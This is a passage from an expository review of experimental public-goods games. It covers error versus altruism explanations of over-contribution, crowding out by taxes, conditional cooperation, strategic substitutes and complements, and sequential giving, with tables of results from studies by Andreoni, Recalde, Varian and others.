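If everyone expected the others to give the equilibrium amount of 4, the curve describing their gifts would be centred on 4. With μ = 1 the standard deviation is 8, so the lower limit of 0 cuts off much more of the curve than the upper limit of 20, which would raise the average gift to 7.6. But players who expected the others to give 7.6 would want to give less. Expectations match behaviour when the average is about 5.8.

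At that point the other three players give about 17 tokens in total, and a self-interested player stops giving once the total reaches 16. The most likely gift is therefore zero, even though the average gift is well above 4. Giving 10 tokens earns a player about one token less than giving nothing, so it is 37% as likely as giving nothing.

The average gift is 4.4 when μ is 0.25 and 7.9 when μ is 4, and it approaches 10 as players' choices become random. Anderson and colleagues prove that in any quadratic game of this kind the average gift lies between the equal-gift equilibrium and half the endowment. Mistakes therefore raise average giving when the equilibrium is below half the endowment and reduce it when the equilibrium is above half.

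Keser argued that errors could not explain the excess giving in her rising-cost experiment, because errors in both directions should cancel out. Anderson and colleagues reply that errors cancel out only if players can give too much by as many tokens as they can give too little. Keser's players had 20 tokens each and did best by giving 7, so they could give as many as 13 too many but at most 7 too few.

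The model also fits the finding by Laury and colleagues that doubling the size of their groups reduced the average gift but raised the total. In the running example, if players care only about their own payoffs and μ stays at 1, going from four players to eight lowers the average gift from 5.8 to 3.8 and raises the total from 23 to 30.

The logit equilibrium model can also account for the decline in giving over time. Anderson and colleagues describe a process in which players keep adjusting their gifts towards higher payoffs, with random disturbances, and which ends at the logit equilibrium wherever it starts. Since first-round gifts average about half the endowment, they should drift towards the self-interested amount and stop before reaching it. The model leaves out players who give now in the hope that others will give later, so it suits experiments that form new groups each round better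 than those that keep groups together.

Some results lie at or beyond the limit of what errors can explain. *The Instability of the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Saijo, 2014) lists average gifts from earlier experiments. In Sefton and Steinberg's game with the concave benefit, players gave an average of 4.42 of their 8 tokens, where the equilibrium was 2. Errors alone could not have raised the average above 4. The excess over 4 is small enough to be chance, but errors alone would produce even an average of 4 only if players ignored the payoffs completely.

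### What altruism adds

Anderson and colleagues model an altruist as someone who adds a fraction a of every other player's payoff to her own. In the running example, she keeps giving until (1 + 3a)·v′(G) = 1. If a is about 0.04, so that she would give up 4 tokens for someone else to receive 100, four such players give 5.8 each without making any mistakes. Completely selfish players with μ = 1 give the same amount on average.

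Wide variation in individual gifts could come from error or from some people being more altruistic than others, so it doesn't separate the two accounts. Altruism also makes the total rise with group size, because a larger group contains more people who benefit, so Laury and colleagues' comparison of groups of five and ten fits both accounts.

When the equilibrium is high, altruism should still raise giving above it, while errors should pull giving below it. Players in Isaac and Walker's games had 62 tokens and, according to Saijo, gave an average of 27.2 when the equilibrium was 12, 27.4 when it was 31 and 44.6 when it was 50. Altruism cannot explain why the average in the last game was below the equilibrium. Anderson and colleagues think it "strains the imagination" to suppose that some players were altruistic and others envious, because the two types would have to balance almost exactly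 when the equilibrium is half the endowment.

Errors alone do not easily explain these figures either, because players gave 15 tokens more than the low equilibrium but only 5 fewer than the high one. Adding some altruism would explain this difference, but it would also predict an average above 31 in the middle game, and the actual average was slightly below that. The penalties for mistakes may have differed between the games, which would also make the deviations unequal.

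Group size is more useful for telling generosity from error in the linear game. Selfish players who make errors give the same amount whatever the group size, because giving a token always costs them the same, whereas altruists give more when more people benefit. With a marginal return of 0.3, average gifts rose from 6% of the endowment in groups of 4 to 23% in groups of 10 and 58% in groups of 40.

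Anderson and colleagues fitted their model to these and other linear games. They estimated the altruism parameter a at 0.067 and the error parameter μ at 2.6 cents, both clearly above zero. They found no sign of warm glow, the pleasure of giving regardless of what it achieves. At a return of 0.3, a person with that degree of altruism and no errors would give everything in a group of more than about 36. But group size had no effect on giving when the return was 0.75, and those data alone provide no evidence of altruism.

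Another way to separate generosity from error is to change how much a gift benefits others without changing what it costs the giver. In *Private costs and public benefits*, Goeree, Holt and Laury did this in a series of one-shot games by setting one return for the giver and another for everyone else. According to Kumakawa and colleagues, the study found that both altruism and errors raised average gifts.

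### Do players understand the payoffs?

If people give too much because they misunderstand the game, a better explanation should reduce their gifts. Laury and colleagues gave some of their groups of five detailed instructions about the declining benefit, and this reduced their gifts. The equal-gift equilibrium was 20 tokens, whether players had 125 tokens or 200.

In Saijo's table, players with summary instructions gave an average of 62 tokens from an endowment of 125 and 71 from an endowment of 200. Players with detailed instructions gave 43 and 44. The average of 43 in the previous section matches these better-informed players. The detailed instructions reduced the excess over the equilibrium by 45% with the smaller endowment and 53% with the larger one.

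The effect of the endowment also nearly vanished. In a game where money kept has constant value, neither a selfish player nor an altruist has a reason to give more because she has 200 tokens instead of 125. Someone who chooses partly at random gives more from a larger endowment, so this change also suggests that the explanation reduced mistakes. The less-informed players gave 62 of their 125 tokens, almost exactly what they would have given by choosing at random.

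However, Kumakawa and colleagues note that the detailed instructions pointed out the equilibrium and the efficient amount as well as explaining the benefit. Some participants may have taken the equilibrium as a suggestion, although the efficient amount could equally have encouraged them to give more.

Even people who understand the payoffs can misjudge what others will give. Saijo considers players who choose the best response to what the others gave in the previous round. If everyone in the running example gives 5 tokens, the others' gifts add up to 15, so each player gives 1 in the next round. The others' gifts then add up to only 3, so each player gives 13. After that, they all alternate between giving nothing and giving 16. The average over this cycle is 8, twice the equilibrium, although nobody is generous or miscalculates.

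If the equilibrium were 16 tokens each, the same behaviour would make contributions cycle between 4 and 20, with an average of 12. The average again lies between the equilibrium and half the endowment, as in the error model. But Saijo acknowledges that nobody seems to have reported such swings in games with this kind of benefit. The swings would also be smaller or absent if players adjusted gradually. Sefton and Steinberg's comparison with rising costs also suggested that misjudging other players explains little of the excess giving.

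### Straight segments instead of curves

In the smooth rising-cost version of the running example, where each token returns 0.5 to its giver, a player who gives three or five tokens instead of four loses only 0.06. Suppose instead that the first four tokens cost 0.25 each, the next twelve cost 0.75 each, and any further tokens cost 2.25 each. Giving four would still be the dominant strategy and giving 16 would still be efficient, but giving three or five instead of four would lose the player 0.25.

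Games with payoffs of this kind are called piecewise linear, and researchers have also used them to study fundraising goals and seed gifts. Menietti and colleagues pooled results from seven versions, all with new groups in every round. The groups of four come from *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time* (Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund, 2018).

| Group | Equilibrium gift | Average gift | Equilibrium choices, all rounds | Equilibrium choices, first round | Equilibrium choices, last round |
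|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 3 | 3.18 | 70% | 66% | 76% |
| Groups of four, low equilibrium | 3 | 4.08 | 51% | 30% | 64% |
| Groups of four, high equilibrium | 7 | 6.67 | 59% | 33% | 74% |

Players had 10 tokens in every version except one, where they had 12. In smooth games with an interior equilibrium, people typically chose the equilibrium at most a third of the time. Here they chose it in 50% to 70% of decisions, and average gifts rose with the equilibrium when it moved from 3 to 7.

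All these games set the equilibrium by putting kinks in the cost of giving rather than the benefit, so giving the equilibrium amount was a dominant strategy. That cannot be the main reason for the improvement, because smooth games with a dominant strategy usually had low rates of equilibrium choices too. Random matching, which discourages players from giving in the hope of a later return, cannot be the main reason either. Sefton and Steinberg's rising-cost game had both a dominant strategy and new groups each round, and players still made the equilibrium choice only 18% of the time.

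Giving participants a complete payoff table does not ensure that they choose the equilibrium either. Andreoni's participants had one in his 1993 experiment with smooth payoffs, and they chose the equilibrium 24% of the time in one version and 34% in another. The shape of the payoffs is the most likely explanation. Menietti and colleagues stress that straight segments are easier to understand, but straight segments also raise the penalty for small mistakes, which in Anderson and colleagues' model would be enough to make people more accurate. Recalde and colleagues' participants saw only a table of final payoffs, with no mention of segments or kinks. This suggests that the higher penalty mattered at least as much as the simpler formula, although regular steps may have made the table easier to read.

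The results do not show how well people would do if the kinks were in the benefit, so that each person had to predict the others' gifts. Menietti ran such a game with pairs in 2012, but the pooled results do not include it.

### Quick decisions

Several experimenters found that people who decide quickly in the linear game give more than people who decide slowly, and some concluded that generosity is intuitive. But in this game, a contribution made by hasty mistake cannot be distinguished from a generous one.

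Recalde and colleagues separated generosity from error by comparing two games in which players had $10 each. The equilibrium gift was $3 in one game and $7 in the other, and the efficient gift was $9 in both. If quick deciders were generous, they should give more than slow deciders in both games, whereas if they were careless, they should give about as much in one game as in the other.

In the first experiment, 160 students decided at their own pace. In a later one, another 160 had to either decide within 35 seconds or wait that long before submitting a decision. The table shows average gifts in the first round.

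| Players | Equilibrium $3 | Equilibrium $7 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster half, own pace | $5.54 | $6.08 |
| Slower half, own pace | $4.56 | $7.05 |
| 35-second limit | $5.85 | $5.55 |
| 35-second wait | $5.43 | $7.38 |

Quick deciders gave about the same in both games, while slow deciders gave very different amounts in each. The time limit had the same effect, so differences between the people who choose to decide quickly and those who don't cannot fully explain the pattern. In the first experiment, the faster half also made 73% of the gifts below the equilibrium, which lower the payoffs of both the giver and the others.

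When Recalde and colleagues then set aside all gifts of exactly $3 and $7, the remaining gifts had similar distributions in the two games. Gifts of $4, $5 and $6 look generous when the equilibrium is $3, but they leave everyone worse off when it is $7. Since these gifts were similarly common in both games, many of those that looked generous were probably mistakes.

People then played ten more rounds. Across the 400 participants in all versions, gifts that reduced everyone's payoff fell from 30% of choices to 8.5%. Average gifts fell towards the equilibrium when it was $3 and rose towards it when it was $7. Learning from mistakes explains both changes, whereas growing selfishness could explain only the fall.

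Only some of the excess giving came from haste, though. When the equilibrium was $3, slower players made almost half of the gifts that cost the giver something but benefited the group. Players who had to wait 35 seconds still gave $5.43 on average. Either they needed more than half a minute to understand the game, or some of them wanted to help the others.

### Signs of deliberate motives

In Recalde and colleagues' groups of four, average giving stayed significantly above the $3 equilibrium in every round, even after people had gained experience, although the median reached $3 by the fifth round. From the fourth round on, average giving in pairs did not differ significantly from the equilibrium. Altruism would explain this difference, since a gift benefits three other people in a group of four but only one in a pair. However, the payoffs also differed, and the efficient gift was lower in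 the pairs.

In the linear game, people may give everything to help the group or to help the others however much they lose themselves. Kumakawa and colleagues designed their Osaka experiment so that these motives would lead to different gifts. They attributed gifts of 0 to 8 to self-interest, because all the equilibria lie in this range. They attributed gifts of 16 to cooperation, because it is efficient for each player to give 16, and gifts of 24 to altruism, because giving everything is best for the partner.

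By this classification, self-interest accounts for 86% of the 3,040 choices, cooperation for 3% and altruism for under 2%. The 86% figure probably overstates deliberate self-interest, because the range from 0 to 8 covers 9 of the 25 possible gifts, so someone choosing at random would fall in it 36% of the time.

How choices changed between versions is better evidence than the totals. Among players with the full grid of payoffs, gifts of 16 rose from 2 out of 760 when they did not know their partner's payoffs to 58 when they did. Players' own payoffs were the same in both versions and equally hard to read. Players could work out that 16 each was best for the pair only if they knew that their partner faced the same payoffs, so these gifts were almost certainly deliberate. But few people made them, and three players accounted for 40 of the 58. One gave 16 in 18 of the 19 rounds, and the other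 two did so in 11 rounds each.

Gifts of 24 seem to have had a different cause. Players who did not know their partner's payoffs made 29 such gifts with the simpler table and only 3 with the full grid. A wish to help one's partner at any cost should not depend on the layout of a table. Most of the choices that Kumakawa and colleagues classify as altruistic were therefore probably mistakes.

Some players have the opposite motive, spite. In the running example, giving 1 token instead of 4 lowers the others' earnings far more than the giver's. In an experiment by Cason, Saijo and Yamato in the United States and Japan, players in pairs gave an average of 7.37 tokens each, where the equilibrium was 8. Each player had 24 tokens, which left more room for mistakes above 8 than below it, so mistakes should have raised the average.

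Kumakawa and colleagues report that Cason, Saijo and others found similar behaviour in 2004, with players giving slightly less than was best for themselves to reduce their partners' payoffs. In both experiments, money kept also had diminishing value, so there was only one equilibrium. Kumakawa and colleagues suggest that this made spite possible, because players could predict what their partner would do. Their own game had many equilibria, so players could not easily tell whether giving little would hurt their partner or just leave the partner to supply the rest.

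If some people are spiteful, researchers cannot assume that every gift below the equilibrium is a mistake. This is probably only a small problem for Recalde and colleagues' method, because spite would not explain why such gifts came mainly from quick deciders or why they became much rarer with practice.

### How much each explanation accounts for

For the linear game, Andreoni estimated in 1995 that errors and concern for others each account for about half of the giving above the equilibrium. Kumakawa and colleagues note that Houser and Kurzban's later experiment supports this. Games with interior equilibria allow a different calculation, because when the equilibrium is high, errors reduce giving while generosity increases it.

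Recalde and colleagues' groups of four gave $1.08 more than the equilibrium when it was $3 (the low game) and $0.33 less when it was $7 (the high game). Menietti and colleagues point out that if the $0.33 shortfall is due entirely to error, and errors are equally large in both games, then error explains only about 30% of the excess in the low game. This is a minimum, because generosity in the high game would have offset part of the effect of errors there. If generosity raised gifts equally in both games, errors would have shifted gifts by about $0.70 in each and would explain 65% of the excess. The true share probably lies in between, since generous players in the high game had only $2 of room between the equilibrium and the efficient gift.

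The effect of Laury and colleagues' instructions falls within the same range, and is the only one of these estimates from a game with a concave benefit. Mistakes appear to explain about half of the excess in groups of four or five. Generosity explains at most the other half, because some players may stay confused even after a detailed explanation, and those in Laury and colleagues' fixed groups may also have given in the hope of encouraging others. When players are in pairs, have clear payoff tables and change partners every round, there is hardly any excess for generosity to explain, and spite can even push giving slightly below the equilibrium.

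## Do people give less when others, or a government, give more?

A self-interested player in the linear game gives nothing whatever the others do, so their contributions can't reduce hers. With diminishing returns, other people's tokens supply the most valuable part of the good, and in the running example she gives one token less for each token they add. She doesn't care where those tokens come from, so she would cut her gift in the same way if a government collected them as a tax and spent them on the good. Economists call this fall in voluntary giving "crowding out".

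### Why a tax can leave the total unchanged

Suppose a government takes 2 tokens from each of the four players and puts all 8 in the pot. Before the tax, each player gave 4 tokens and kept 16. Players still gain from giving another token only until the pot holds 16, so they now add 8 between them, or 2 each if they share equally. The pot then holds 16 tokens, as before, and each player still keeps 16 and ends with 34.

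Peter Warr (1983) and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) showed that this neutrality result holds for a much wider range of payoffs, including those in which money kept has diminishing value. If everyone else cuts their gift by the amount of their tax, a taxed player can still reach every combination of money kept and public good that she could reach before, except those in which she pays less than the tax. She chose to give at least that much before the tax, so her old choice is still her best one. The same is true of every other player, so the old outcome is still an equilibrium.

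The argument fails if the tax is larger than the gifts it replaces. A tax of 5 tokens each puts 20 in the pot, where a further token returns only 0.94 to its giver, so voluntary giving stops. The total rises from 16 to 20 and each player's payoff from 34 to 36.9. The players withdraw 16 tokens while the tax brings in 20, so crowding out is 80%. Any further increase in the tax raises the total by the same amount, and a tax of 16 tokens each would bring it to the efficient level of 64.

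The effect of a tax that funds the public good also depends on who pays it. In the earlier game, where a player's payoff is the tokens kept multiplied by the total, four players had 40, 20, 10 and 10 tokens. The richest gave 20 and the others gave nothing. A tax of 6 tokens on her alone would reduce her gift to 14 and leave the total at 20. If the other three paid 2 tokens each instead, she would give 17 and the total would rise to 23, because they had no gifts to cut and she would cut hers by only half of what they paid.

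The result also assumes that the government spends all the revenue on the same good, and that people care only about the money they keep and the total provided. Bernheim and Bagwell extended the reasoning to public goods within families and found that all taxes and transfers could be neutral. They argued, according to Andreoni's *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (1993), that the theory predicts much more neutrality than is credible.

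### The pleasure of giving

Andreoni's own objection is that people may also get a warm glow from giving. They don't get this pleasure from paying a tax, so a tax is only a partial substitute for a gift.

In the running example, suppose the first token a player gives voluntarily brings pleasure worth about an eighth of a token, and that this falls steadily to nothing by the eighth token. Without a tax, each player gives 4.8 tokens and the total is 19.2. A tax of 2 tokens each reduces each player's gift to 3.2 and raises the total, including the tax, to 20.8, so crowding out is again 80%. Players don't cut their gifts by the full 2 tokens because each further token they cut would have brought more pleasure than the one before.

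The tax changes the total only because the pleasure of giving declines with each token given. If every token brought the same pleasure, worth 0.05 tokens, the total without a tax would also be 19.2, but the tax would leave it unchanged. Chan, Godby and colleagues (1998), in *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, derive the same condition for a different payoff formula. People can therefore enjoy giving and give more than the selfish amount, yet still offset a tax completely.

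### How much gifts fell in the laboratory

Estimates from real charities put crowding out far below 100%. Andreoni cites figures of about 28% and 5% for charitable giving in general and 13% for public radio. These estimates can't identify the reason, which could be that people enjoy giving or that some other assumption fails, such as the assumption that donors know what the government spends.

Andreoni therefore tested the theory with 108 students in groups of three. Each student had 7 tokens per round and a table of payoffs for every combination of their own gift and the other two players' total. The theory predicted that each would give 3 tokens in equilibrium, while the efficient gift was 6 each. The students played 20 rounds, and Andreoni reshuffled the groups every four rounds. Some participants paid a tax of 2 tokens, which lowered their equilibrium voluntary gift to 1.

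Each round, Chan and colleagues gave 60 participants 20 tokens apiece and put them in new groups of three. The equilibrium was 5 tokens each. Every participant faced taxes of 0, 3 and 5 tokens in different rounds.

In both experiments, taxed players contributed more in total than untaxed ones. Part of the increase was automatic, because some untaxed players gave less than the tax would have taken from them. The last column removes this effect by counting any untaxed gift smaller than the tax as equal to the tax.

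| Experiment | Average gift without tax | Average with tax, including the tax | Crowding out | Crowding out after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni, tax of 2 | 2.78 | 3.35 | 71.5% | 84% |
| Chan and colleagues, tax of 3 | 4.90 | 5.93 | 66% | 82% |
| Chan and colleagues, tax of 5 | 4.90 | 6.50 | 68% | 93% |

Some of the increase remains even after the adjustment. In Andreoni's experiment, 39% of taxed players' contributions were 4 tokens or more, including the tax, compared with 26% of untaxed players' contributions. A minimum of 2 tokens could not by itself produce this difference. Andreoni also tested whether the increase came from the smaller payoff table that taxed players saw. Average contributions were 3.35 tokens when players saw a full-sized table with the impossible choices left blank, and 3.50 when he added rows and columns to the smaller table, so the layout made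 little difference.

Warm glow does not explain these results well. It should have raised untaxed gifts above the equilibrium, but they averaged slightly below it in both experiments. It also predicts that a larger tax raises the total by more, but Chan and colleagues found a significant change in the distribution of contributions, after allowing for the minimum, with a tax of 3 and not with a tax of 5. The result for the tax of 5 is weaker evidence, because the test could have missed a small effect.

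Andreoni suggests that the tax reassured generous players, because it guaranteed that the other two would each give at least 2 tokens. Someone willing to give but afraid of being exploited might then give more. Andreoni credits Vernon Smith with observing that this could happen even if nobody enjoys giving for its own sake.

Later experiments found even more crowding out. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann repeated Andreoni's conditions in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis* and found almost complete crowding out. Gronberg, Luccasen and colleagues (2012) used a game with a dominant strategy in the upper half of the range in *Are tax-financed contributions to a public good completely crowded-out?* Crowding out was still incomplete, but greater than in earlier studies.

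The benefit did not diminish in money terms in any of these games. In Andreoni's game, a player who gave 3 tokens gained 13 cents when the others' total rose from 5 to 6, and 15 cents when it rose from 6 to 7. Gifts were substitutes in that game because money kept was worth more when the pot held more. In Gronberg and colleagues' game, one player's gift did not affect another's best choice, and a self-interested player cut her gift only because the tax had already contributed part of it for her. The experiments are good tests of neutrality, which covers all these cases, but they do not show how people respond when each addition to a good brings less benefit than the last.

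The gap between laboratory and field estimates may come from differences in how much of the good already exists. Many different motives can explain a single measurement of incomplete crowding out, so Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, measured it at several levels of provision. They found that crowding out fell as others gave more, as one would expect if people care about both the good and the act of giving. Once others have provided plenty, a donor's remaining reason to give is mostly the pleasure of giving, or warm glow, which other people's gifts do not replace. However, warm glow was weak in their experiment, and concern for the recipients explained most of the giving.

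### Giving more when others do

Many people instead give more when others give more, which researchers call conditional cooperation. Researchers usually test for it by asking each participant how much they would give for every possible average gift by the rest of the group. *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022) cites an earlier survey of such tests in the linear game, which classified 39% of participants as strong conditional cooperators, who match the others' average almost exactly. Another 26% gave nothing or almost nothing whatever the others did.

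In the linear game, matching any positive gift costs a player money but helps the group, so deliberate matching looks the same as blind matching. Fallucchi and colleagues added three games in which a self-interested player would give something. They asked 148 participants, in groups of four with 20 tokens each, to state how much they would give in response to the others' gifts in all four games. The equilibrium gift was 7 tokens in each new game, but a player's best response stayed at 7 in one, rose with the others' gifts in another, and fell in the third.

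In the game with diminishing returns, a self-interested player would give 9 tokens if the others gave nothing, 7 if they gave 7 each, and 4 if they gave 15 each. Participants who had given little or nothing in the linear game typically followed this pattern. The strong conditional cooperators, who made up 27% of the sample, typically followed it only until the others' average reached 7. Above that, they matched the others, so if the others gave 15 each, they would give about 15 rather than 4. Their contributions therefore fell and then rose as the others gave more.

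This makes confusion an unlikely explanation for most of the matching. Someone who matched blindly would give nothing when the others gave nothing, although giving 9 would be better for both that player and the group. Only four of the 148 participants systematically made choices of this kind in all three new games. Fallucchi and colleagues also doubt that warm glow is responsible, because it would have to appear exactly when the others' gifts passed the equilibrium. They favour a model in which people lose

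ρ × (others' average − own gift)²

if they give less than the others' average, and nothing if they give more. The number ρ measures how much a person dislikes falling short of the norm set by the others. People with a large ρ match the others' gifts, and people with a small one give only slightly more than the selfish amount. The weak conditional cooperators, 22% of the sample, behaved roughly like people with a small ρ.

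Whether matching raises the total depends on who else is in the group. If all four players in the running example match one another, they can keep giving 10 tokens each. But if three match and the fourth is selfish, the fourth gives nothing when the others give 10. Each of the three then sees the other players giving an average of only 6.7 and gives less, which lowers the average further. In the linear game, gifts would keep falling until nobody gave anything. With diminishing returns, they stop falling when the total is back at 16, because giving less would then be against the players' own interest. The three who match may end up supplying all 16 tokens, and so pay for the whole good without making it any larger.

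In Fallucchi and colleagues' game, a self-interested player's best response also fell by only a ninth of a token for each token the others gave, compared with a whole token in the running example. A token in the pot was always worth 40 pence to each group member. When the benefit diminishes, each matching gift helps the others less, which may weaken the wish to match. In games with diminishing benefits, Guttman's participants gave more when others did, whereas Laury and colleagues' participants gave less.

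### Does substitution make groups less cooperative?

Economists call gifts strategic complements when a player's best response rises with other players' gifts, and strategic substitutes when it falls. Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, compared the two. In their experiment, 110 students played 30 rounds in fixed pairs, each choosing a number from 0 to 28. The equilibrium was 14, and in half of the games the pair earned most if both chose 25.5. In the other half, lower numbers helped the partner, and the results were similar. The equilibrium payoff, the cooperative payoff and the highest payoff from exploiting a cooperative partner were the same under substitutes and complements. For each unit increase in the partner's choice, the best response fell by 0.3 under substitutes and rose by 0.3 under complements.

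Pairs averaged 0.20 under substitutes and 0.45 under complements, on a scale where 0 is the equilibrium and 1 is full cooperation. The difference was not significant in the first round, so it largely developed as the pairs interacted.

Substitution can reduce cooperation even if it makes nobody less generous. Suppose one player chooses 24 and the other is selfish. The selfish player chooses 11 under substitutes and 17 under complements, so the pair's average is 17.5 in the first case and 20.5 in the second.

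The same reasoning applies when everyone is a little generous. If each player gives d tokens more than their best response, the average gift exceeds the equilibrium by

d/(1 − r),

where r is the change in a player's best response when each of the others gives one more token. In the running example r is −3, because three other players each give one more token. If everyone gave one token more than was best for themselves, the average gift would therefore rise by only a quarter of a token, as the players would also respond to one another's generosity by cutting back.

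People give more when others give more if their gifts are complements, meaning that each player's gift is worth more when the rest give more. Lappalainen (2018), in *Cooperation and Strategic Complementarity*, had 80 participants play in groups of five that changed every round. Each had 10 tokens, and the equilibrium gift was 2. When a player's best response did not depend on what the others gave, people gave 3.26 tokens on average. When gifts were complements, they gave 6.43, with no drop in the last rounds.

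Comparing gifts with the best response instead of the equilibrium removes this apparently large difference in generosity. In the table, the figures for Potters and Suetens' pairs are based on the distance from 14 towards the cooperative choice.

| Game | r | Average choice above the equilibrium | Average choice above the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potters and Suetens, substitutes | −0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
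| Potters and Suetens, complements | 0.3 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Lappalainen, no interaction | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Lappalainen, complements | 0.75 | 4.4 | 1.1 |

Within each experiment, people went beyond their own interest by similar amounts, and the way their choices interacted then multiplied or reduced the effect. Substitution therefore seems to weaken cooperation mainly through other players' reactions, and much less by making people unwilling to cooperate.

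Potters and Suetens conclude that contributions should be lower for public goods with decreasing returns than for those with increasing returns. This is plausible, but neither their experiment nor Lappalainen's directly tested a good with decreasing returns. Lappalainen's had no version with substitutes, and the substitution in Potters and Suetens' pairs was mild. With an r of −3, as in the running example, the same generosity would have much less effect on the total.

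Potters and Suetens also found that matching can overcome substitution. When one player became more cooperative, the partner on average did too in the next round, even under substitutes, where self-interest favoured doing the opposite. This was mainly due to pairs who eventually reached full cooperation, who made up 11 of the 27 pairs under substitutes and 11 of the 28 under complements. Their cooperation nearly always lasted until the final few rounds. They took 14 rounds on average to reach full cooperation under substitutes, compared with 7 under complements.

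Under substitutes, the remaining pairs averaged −0.08 on the cooperation scale, slightly worse than if both had been selfish, and a cooperative move by one player had no significant effect on the other. Under complements, they averaged 0.20. So two willing partners who stay together can sustain cooperation even under substitutes, but a willing player with a selfish partner achieves little.

Substitution may even help cooperation start. Mermer, Müller and Suetens (2021), in *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes*, studied pairs whose games had no fixed end. First-round choices were more cooperative under substitutes, which they attribute to lower risk, because a player who cooperates alone loses less than under complements. They found that this advantage did not last, because players under complements were more inclined to follow a partner's cooperative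 moves in later rounds.

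## Does the first mover free-ride on those who follow?

In the running example, any division of the 16 tokens is an equilibrium when the players all choose at once. When they move in turn and can see what earlier players gave, only one division is possible if everyone is selfish and looks ahead.

The way to find it is to start with the last player, who brings the total up to 16 whatever the others have left for her to add. The third player can foresee this. Any token he gives towards the 16 replaces one that she would have given, so it costs him a token and adds nothing to the good. He therefore gives nothing, and the first and second players give nothing for the same reason. The last player gives all 16 tokens and ends with 22, while the other three end with 38 each. (A first player who didn't look ahead would see an empty pot and give the 16 tokens herself.)

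The total is the same as before, so the order of moves here only determines who contributes. The last player might threaten to give nothing unless the others contribute, which would give them a reason to share the cost if they believed her. But if nobody has contributed by her turn, carrying out the threat leaves her with 20 tokens, instead of 22 if she contributes. Such a threat works only if the others think she cares about something besides her own payoff.

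### How the order of moves can lower the total

Varian (1990), in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, showed that the order of contributions can also change how much a group provides. His main model has two players, a concave benefit from the public good, and a constant marginal value of money.

In the running example, Ann values the good 5% more than the other three players do. She gives 19 tokens if everyone chooses at once or if she moves last. If she moves earlier, she can give nothing and leave the last player to bring the total up to 16. Ann then ends with about 39 tokens instead of 23, but the good is smaller and the group's combined payoff falls from about 146 to 137.

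She can't do this when everyone chooses at once, because the others know she would want to top the pot up to 19. By moving first, she commits herself to leaving it at 16.

A first mover who values the good much more than the next player may still prefer to pay for it. In one of Varian's examples, each player's benefit is a·ln G, where G is the total contributed and a measures how much that player values the good. A player acting alone gives a. If the first mover's a is 1 and she pays, her payoff from the game is ln 1 − 1, or −1. If she free-rides, the second player gives a₂, the second player's own valuation, and the first mover's payoff is ln a₂. She therefore pays only if a₂ is below 1/e, or about 37% of her own valuation.

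The order matters even for identical players when money kept has diminishing value. In the earlier game where a player's payoff is the tokens kept multiplied by the total, four players who choose at once give 4 tokens each, and everyone's payoff is 256. If they move in turn, an earlier player who gives one token less shrinks the good by only half a token, because the last player makes up the other half. She therefore loses less by holding back than she did when nobody could react. The first three players give nothing and the last gives 10. The last player's payoff is 100 and the others get 200 each, so even the free-riders do worse than when everyone chose at once. Varian shows that moving in turn doesn't raise the total for two players with payoffs of this more general kind either.

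### Who would pay most to go first?

Going first is valuable in Varian's model, so players might bid for it. The player who values the good least would bid the most.

Suppose Ann and Ben, one of the others, are the only players. Ann ends with about 39 tokens if she goes first and 23 if she goes second, so she would pay up to 16 to go first. Ben ends with 41 if he goes first and 22 if he goes second, so he would pay up to 19. Whoever goes first free-rides on the other, and Ben bids more because Ann would give 19 tokens if she went second, while he would give only 16. Varian proves that the player with the lower valuation always bids more, provided that the valuations are close enough for either player to free-ride when going first. An auction for first place would therefore produce the order in which the players give more in total.

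On this reasoning, fundraisers who want a large total should ask the least enthusiastic donors first. But many open a campaign by announcing a large gift, as Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund (2009) note in *Seeds to Succeed*.

### When players don't know one another's valuations

Ann's plan depends on knowing that Ben will contribute. If he might not care about the good at all, she risks an empty pot by giving nothing. In the running example, though, that risk has to be large before it changes a selfish player's choice. Her first token is worth 1.25 to her if nobody else would have given it and nothing otherwise, so she gives something only if the chance that Ben doesn't care is above 80%. At 90%, she would give about 9 tokens.

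Such caution can reverse Varian's result. Bag and Roy (2008), in *On Sequential and Simultaneous Contributions under Incomplete Information*, identify conditions under which people who know only their own valuation of the good give more on average when they contribute in turn than when they contribute simultaneously. They assume that each dollar kept is worth the same and that people care about contributions only through the total, so the reversal doesn't depend on warm glow or fairness.

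Whether a fundraiser raises more by revealing each gift as it arrives or by keeping gifts secret depends on how valuations vary. According to *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* (Shi, Fabrizi and Lippert, 2025), revealing gifts does most to discourage free-riding by people with high valuations, while secrecy does most to discourage it by people with low valuations. Revealing gifts raises more if high valuations are common or far above the low ones, and secrecy raises more otherwise.

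### Nearly equal valuations in the laboratory

Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, tested games of this kind with 126 students at the University of Wisconsin. The students played 14 rounds in pairs that changed every round. Each unit of the good cost 10 cents, and the benefit was concave. One partner would have bought 9 units if acting alone, and the other 8.

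In one version, the partners chose at the same time. In another, the partner who valued the public good more moved first. A third version, called a best-shot game, kept that order, but only the larger of the two gifts counted, so the smaller one was wasted.

| Game | Predicted gifts (higher valuation, lower valuation) | Average gifts | Pairs exactly at the prediction, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
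| At once | 9 and 0 | 4.4 and 4.1 | 1% |
| In turn | 0 and 8 | 3.1 and 4.0 | 17% |
| In turn, only the larger gift counts | 0 and 8 | 2.4 and 5.0 | 61% |

In the first two games, partners shared the cost almost equally instead of leaving it to one person. The average total was 8.6 units when they chose at the same time and 7.2 when they moved in turn. Varian's model predicts a lower total when partners move in turn, but the difference shrank to 0.6 units in the last five rounds. Since the predicted totals were only one unit apart, the experiment was a weak test of whether moving in turn changes the total.

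The second movers' replies explain why first movers didn't simply free-ride. When players moved in turn, first movers gave nothing about a quarter of the time. Their partners should then have bought 8 units and earned 35 cents, leaving the first mover with $1.14. But in 31% of these cases, the partner bought nothing and both earned nothing. First movers could therefore earn more on average by giving something. However, when they gave 8 or more units, the median reply was zero.

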